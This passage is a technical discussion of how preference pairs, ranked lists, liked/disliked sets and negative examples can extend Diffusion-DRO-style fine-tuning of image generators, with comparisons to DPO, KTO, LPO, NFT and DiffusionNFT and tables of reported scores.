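$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(x^w\mid c) - \nabla\log p_\theta(x^l\mid c)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's. At the start of training the model is identical to the original, so $\Delta$ is 0 and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is one half for every pair. Once the model ranks a pair correctly with $\Delta = 3$, $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is only about 0.05, so hard pairs keep their influence longer than easy ones.

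All 58,960 prompts with at least one untied comparison in Pick-a-Pic v2 can contribute in this way, compared with at most 500 in Diffusion-DRO. Using pairs removes the skew caused by scores, but the skew caused by popularity remains because prompts with many comparisons still have more influence.

Pairs would also fit into Diffusion-DRO's own loss. Wu and colleagues point out that Diffusion-DPO's loss closely resembles theirs, with a sigmoid where they maximise the margin directly. For a prompt with no expert image, one could add the term

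$$\max\big(m,\; -(G_{\text{winner}} - G_{\text{loser}})\big)$$

where each $G$ is the amount by which the trained model beats the original at finding the noise in that image. Both images have the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(c)$ cancels as before. This would be a simple way to carry out the first proposal, though it gives up the idea of learning from demonstrations alone.

### Can two poor images teach a model anything?

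Wu and colleagues object in their introduction that a comparison between two poor images gives the model no positive reference. They are partly right, because the comparison shows which image is better but not what a good one looks like.

Suppose a prompt asks for three pigs, and the model draws three pigs 5% of the time, two pigs 20% of the time and one pig 75% of the time. The data contain only one preference pair, in which two pigs are preferred to one. If training multiplies the odds of two pigs by $e$ and divides those of one pig by $e$, the share of correct pictures rises from 5% to just under 6%, because the most common mistake becomes rarer. But if the model started with two pigs 75% of the time and one pig 20% of the time, the same update would cut the share of correct pictures to 2.3%, even though the model would still get better at favoring two pigs over one.

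A neural network treats the three outcomes as related, so it might learn from the pair that more pigs are better and extend that to three, or it might learn that two is the right number. The objection is therefore strongest when the data contain only one kind of mistake, and weaker when the comparisons cover a range of mistakes and all point towards the correct picture.

Some evidence suggests that the winning image in a pair doesn't have to be excellent. FiFA, which selects pairs mainly by the gap between the two images, scored higher on PickScore than a rule that kept the pairs with the highest-scoring winners. Wu and colleagues also tested something close to their own first proposal when they prepared their baselines. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 500 selected images, then continued with Diffusion-DPO or Diffusion-KTO on the much larger dataset. Each cell gives the mean score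 on Pick-a-Pic v2, then on HPDv2.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.68 / 20.92 | 0.18 / 0.22 | 0.3369 / 0.3532 |
| SFT on 500 selected images | 21.24 / 21.55 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.3293 / 0.3415 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 / 21.66 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.3334 / 0.3454 |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 21.25 / 21.56 | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.3296 / 0.3416 |

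Training on pairs after SFT restored 54% of the lost CLIP Score on Pick-a-Pic and 33% on HPDv2, while the preference scores rose slightly. One would expect this if pairs from many prompts repaired some of the damage from training on a few hundred prompts. But the experiment doesn't show which pairs helped. The recovery may have come entirely from prompts with at least one good image, so testing the objection would require training on pairs in which both images fail.

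Training on pairs can also reduce the variety of a model's outputs, even when the loss includes every prompt. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters, four labelled good and four bad. After Diffusion-DPO training on random pairs, the model's points deviated from the ideal distribution, and with longer training the model overfitted and its outputs became less varied.

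### Ranked lists

The second proposal concerns information that a binary split throws away. If a prompt has three images and only the best becomes an expert demonstration, training ignores which of the other two is better. Wu and colleagues cite *LiPO*, a paper on language models in which Liu, Qin and colleagues point out that annotators often rank several responses at once, since this spreads out the effort of reading the prompt.

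The usual model for such rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: a person picks the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ listed from first place to last, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K \mid c) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

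Suppose three images A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that A comes first is $e^2/(e^2+e+1)$, or 0.67. The chance that B then beats C is $e/(e+1)$, or 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. Subtracting 10 from all three scores multiplies every numerator and denominator by $e^{-10}$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a list of terrible images counts as much as a list of excellent ones with the same score gaps.

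*Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to train image generators. Its method, Diffusion-LPO, combines users' feedback on the images for a caption into one ranked list and trains the generator to prefer each image to all those below it. As in DPO, the implied reward $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the score. Rafailov and colleagues had already derived this form for language models in an appendix to the DPO paper and shown that $Z(c)$ cancels for lists too.

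At the start of training all three implied rewards are 0, so every ranking has a probability of one sixth. Differentiating the log-probability gives the direction in which training pushes each image's implied reward:

| Image | Selecting only the best | Three separate pairs | One ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | up | +1 | +2/3 |
| B | ignored | 0 | +1/6 |
| C (worst) | ignored | −1 | −5/6 |

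Training on the list makes B slightly more likely, because B beats C once A is removed from the comparison. This happens even if B is also a poor picture. Ranked lists thus have the same weakness as pairs, since they order the images without showing whether any of them is acceptable.

Bai and colleagues report that Diffusion-LPO consistently outperformed pairwise DPO baselines in visual quality and preference alignment in tests on image generation, image editing and personalised preferences. This supports the idea that lists contain useful information, but average quality does not show whether results improved on hard prompts.

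Lists from Pick-a-Pic cover no more prompts than pairs do, since any list of two or more images contains a pair. The lists may also not always give a complete ranking. The web application replaces the losing image after each comparison, so if A beats B and then loses to C, the full order is C, A, B. But if A beats both B and C, nobody has compared B with C.

Rankings may be least reliable where all the images are about equally bad, because annotators then have little basis for ordering them. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) handles such errors by treating the ranking of a given list as uncertain and training against an unfavourable ordering. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* instead uses continuous reward scores for all candidate images of a prompt, which preserves the difference between a narrow win and a clear one but reintroduces a scorer and its mistakes.

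### Separate sets of liked and disliked images

Diffusion-KTO does without pairs or lists and needs only a label of liked or disliked for each image. It gives each image the same implied reward as DPO but compares it with a reference level $z$ instead of with another image. In simplified form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U\!\left(\pm\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} - z\right)\right)\right]$$

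with a plus sign for liked images and a minus sign for disliked ones. The function $U$ increases with its argument, so training moves liked images above the reference level and disliked ones below it. A prompt can contribute with a single image, even if nobody liked any of its images.

The liked and disliked images may then differ in subject as well as quality, which is why Wu and colleagues warn about cats. Suppose cats appear in 10% of liked images and 30% of disliked images, in sets of equal size. Only a quarter of the cat pictures are then liked, so a model can lower its loss by making cats less likely. The effect would probably be strongest for prompts that leave the subject open, such as "an animal on a sofa". When a prompt asks for a cat, the model might produce a less recognisable one.

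Pairs avoid this because the winner and loser both come from the cat prompt. Liked and disliked sets made by splitting pairs also avoid it, as long as every comparison adds one image to each set. But if each image counts only once, a user who keeps the same picture through ten comparisons adds one liked image and ten disliked ones. People may make the most comparisons when a prompt keeps giving disappointing results, in which case the disliked set would contain more images from hard prompts.

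Selecting the disliked images by score across all prompts would be much worse. In the invented example with easy and hard prompts, 98% of the 500 highest-scoring images come from easy prompts, and by symmetry 98% of the 500 lowest-scoring images come from hard ones. A model could tell these sets apart almost perfectly from the prompt alone, without learning anything about what makes an image good. Anyone adding non-expert data to Diffusion-DRO as negative examples should therefore choose them within each prompt.

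Wu and colleagues don't test whether Diffusion-KTO makes models avoid a subject. Its released version had higher CLIP Scores than the original model on both test sets, so it shows no sign of generally ignoring prompts. In their own runs after SFT, Diffusion-KTO barely changed the average scores. This could mean that the disliked images provided little additional information, or just that the official settings were too weak for an already fine-tuned model.

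Jiang and colleagues found another use for the two sets. They fine-tune one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, each with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. At every step of generation they add the difference between the two predictions to the original model's prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + g\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

The number $g$ sets the strength of the effect. When both sets come from the same pairs, both copies learn about cats to a similar degree, and the subtraction should remove most of this. It would not remove a difference in subject between the sets, so the warning about cats applies here too. Jiang and colleagues report that the method consistently outperforms Diffusion-DPO and produces more varied images.

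### Wrong answers in mathematics

Negative examples can also come from the model itself. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning), trained language models on their own right and wrong answers to mathematics questions.

The method relies on a simple identity. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, its answers are a mixture of right answers, distributed as $\pi^+$, and wrong ones, distributed as $\pi^-$:

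$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi^+ + (1-p)\,\pi^-$$

Given the old model and $p$, knowing one part of the mixture determines the other. A model of the right answers therefore implies a model of the wrong ones, and training can fit both at once. Let $R$ be the new model's probability for an answer divided by the old model's. The loss is

$$-\log R \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -\log\frac{1-pR}{1-p}\ \text{ for a wrong answer.}$$

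Both losses are zero at the start, when $R=1$. The loss for a right answer falls as the answer becomes more likely, and the loss for a wrong answer falls as it becomes less likely. If two of eight answers are right, $p$ is 0.25, and each wrong answer initially pushes $p/(1-p)$, or one third, as hard as a right one, so the six wrong answers together push as hard as the two right ones.

For a question that the model never answers correctly, $p$ is 0 and the loss for a wrong answer is always $-\log 1 = 0$. Chen and colleagues exclude such questions from training, along with those that the model always answers correctly. NFT learns from wrong answers only on questions with at least one right answer, so it cannot recover the questions that rejection sampling misses completely.

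The table compares the percent accuracy of NFT and rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on the right answers, for two Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Both methods used the same questions and general settings.

| Test | 7B, right answers only | 7B, NFT | 32B, right answers only | 32B, NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 79.7 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| MATH500 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 88.4 |
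| OlympiadBench | 44.3 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 55.0 |
| Minerva Math | 38.6 | 40.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 29.9 | 37.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 19.1 | 31.5 |
| Average | 48.3 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The averages before training were 31.6 and 29.6, so right answers alone produced about 80% of the total gain at both sizes. For the larger model, the wrong answers helped most on the difficult tests, adding 12.4 points on AIME 2025 but only 1.4 on AMC 2023, partly because accuracy on AMC was already above 90%. The smaller model doesn't show this pattern, and the individual differences are unreliable because each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

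A model could do better on hard tests by learning more from questions it sometimes solves, even if the training data covers no new questions. Training on wrong answers may also improve coverage indirectly. In these experiments, models trained only on right answers gave less varied responses over time, while those trained with NFT gave more varied ones. Since the model generates new answers in every round, more variety could help it solve a question that training had previously left out. Chen and colleagues see the variety as a sign of more exploration, but they don't count how many omitted questions return to the training data as a result.

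They also found that the weight of each question matters. It follows from their loss that, with equal weights, the average first update for a question is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

A question with a 90% pass rate then has about 9.5 times the weight of one with a 5% pass rate. Two weightings that favour hard questions both gave better results than equal weights. The more moderate one multiplies by $1-p$, which leaves $\nabla p$. Right answers alone give the same first update on average, so including wrong answers only makes that update less noisy. Wrong answers start to change the direction in later updates on the same batch of answers.

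Chen and colleagues limit the penalty a wrong answer receives when its probability rises. Relaxing this limit too far made the penalties too harsh and lowered accuracy.

### Below-average images

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, adapted the method to image models. Images usually get a continuous score instead of a verdict of right or wrong, so they first turn the score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1:

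$$r = \frac12 + \frac12\,\text{clip}\!\left[\frac{s(c,x)-\bar s(c)}{Z_c},\,-1,\,1\right]$$

Here $\bar s(c)$ is the average score of the prompt's images, and the constant $Z_c$ sets the scale. "Clip" means that values below −1 become −1 and values above 1 become 1. With $Z_c = 1$, three cat pictures scoring 24, 23 and 22 get values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Three pig pictures scoring 20, 19 and 18 get the same values.

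The model they trained, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, predicts a velocity $v$, the direction between image and noise, instead of the noise itself. The loss is

$$r\,\|v^{+}_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^{-}_\theta - v\|^2$$

$$v^{+}_\theta = (1-\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} + \lambda v_\theta, \qquad v^{-}_\theta = (1+\lambda)\,v_{\text{old}} - \lambda v_\theta$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls the strength of the training. When the new prediction $v_\theta$ moves away from the old one, $v^{-}_\theta$ moves in the opposite direction, so fitting $v^{-}_\theta$ to a bad image pushes $v_\theta$ away from that image. In the first update, each image's pull is proportional to $2r-1$, so the best cat picture and the best pig picture pull the model toward them equally, the worst ones push it away equally, and the average ones have no effect. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the method to another kind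 of generator, describes this as finding a direction of improvement instead of treating the selected images as the destination.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the part of the loss for bad images, the scores collapsed almost at once, so their method depends on negative examples. They contrast this with language models, where training on right answers alone remains a strong baseline. Image models can also improve without negative examples, as Wu and colleagues' SFT model did on most scores after training only on selected images. Those images came from other generators, whereas Zheng and colleagues repeatedly trained their model on its own images. Without the negative part of the loss, that model mostly copies what it already produces, and its errors may build up from round to round.

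With the full loss, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 updates. The starting score was low partly because the images were generated without classifier-free guidance, with which the original model scores 0.63. Even so, the model learned to satisfy nearly all of the test prompts without any outside examples. This weakens the objection that a model can't learn from poor images, especially since the reward gives partial credit. A picture with two of the three requested pigs can score higher than a picture with one, so the model can learn even from a group of images that all fail.

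Zheng and colleagues' experiment isn't a pure test of the objection, because some of the images were correct. They generate 24 images per prompt, so a prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 71% chance of at least one correct image in each round. GenEval's training and test prompts also follow the same patterns.

Negative examples can't make up for a score that measures the wrong thing. The same paper gives results for Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from both above-average and below-average images for each prompt. Training for PickScore raised the model's PickScore from 22.34 to 23.50, but its GenEval score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

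### Weighting imperfect examples

A different approach treats the leftover images as imperfect demonstrations and imitates them with smaller weights. Robotics researchers do this when they have a few expert recordings and many mediocre ones. In discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning, they train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then give more weight to mediocre recordings that look like expert ones.

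Applied to Diffusion-DRO's selection, this would reproduce the skew. If the classifier sees equally many examples from the expert set $E$ and the whole pool $U$, and gives an example a probability $d$ of being expert, a perfect classifier satisfies

$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p_E(c,x)}{p_U(c,x)} = \frac{p_E(c)}{p_U(c)}\cdot\frac{p_E(x\mid c)}{p_U(x\mid c)}$$

The factor $p_E(c)/p_U(c)$ is the skew, the prompt's share of the selection divided by its share of the pool. It is zero for a prompt with no selected images, so all of that prompt's images get zero weight. A real classifier makes errors and might give some weight to images that resemble the selected ones, but it could also learn that any image with several objects is not expert material. To avoid the skew, the weights would have to depend only on how good an image is for its own prompt.

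Even with such weights, imperfect examples help only if they are better, on average, than what the model already produces. Suppose 5% of the pool's images for one kind of prompt are correct, and each correct image gets ten times the weight of a wrong one. Correct images then make up 34% of the total weight. Training on this mix would help a model that succeeds 5% of the time but could harm one that succeeds half the time. If none of the images is correct, imitating them teaches the model to repeat their mistakes, whatever their weights.

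Weighted imitation differs from using the images in comparisons mainly because the better of two failures can be useful as the winner of a pair but harmful as a demonstration. It is therefore most promising for images in the middle of the range that missed the global cut-off because of their prompts but are still good pictures of what those prompts describe.

### A sharper signal or wider coverage

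Adding unselected examples can improve a model in two ways. It can show the model more clearly what is good and bad about its images for prompts it already trains on, or it can add prompts that were missing. Either can raise average scores, so the methods are easier to compare by the conditions a prompt must meet to influence training.

| Method | What a prompt needs |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DRO | An image among the 500 highest scores |
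| Diffusion-DPO | Two images and a preference between them |
| Diffusion-LPO | A ranking of two or more images |
| Diffusion-KTO | One liked or disliked image |
| NFT | At least one right and one wrong answer |
| DiffusionNFT | Images with different scores |
| Classifier-weighted imitation | An image that resembles the expert set |

Adding only the rejected images for Diffusion-DRO's selected prompts would give the model a sharper signal but no new prompt coverage. Adding pairs from the other 58,000 or so prompts would provide both. An experiment could separate the two effects by training one model on the 500 selected images, a second on those images plus pairs for the same prompts, and a third on those images plus equally many pairs from prompts that were left out. The second model's lead over the first would measure the value of the sharper signal, and any lead of the third over the second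 on hard prompts would be evidence that broader coverage helps.
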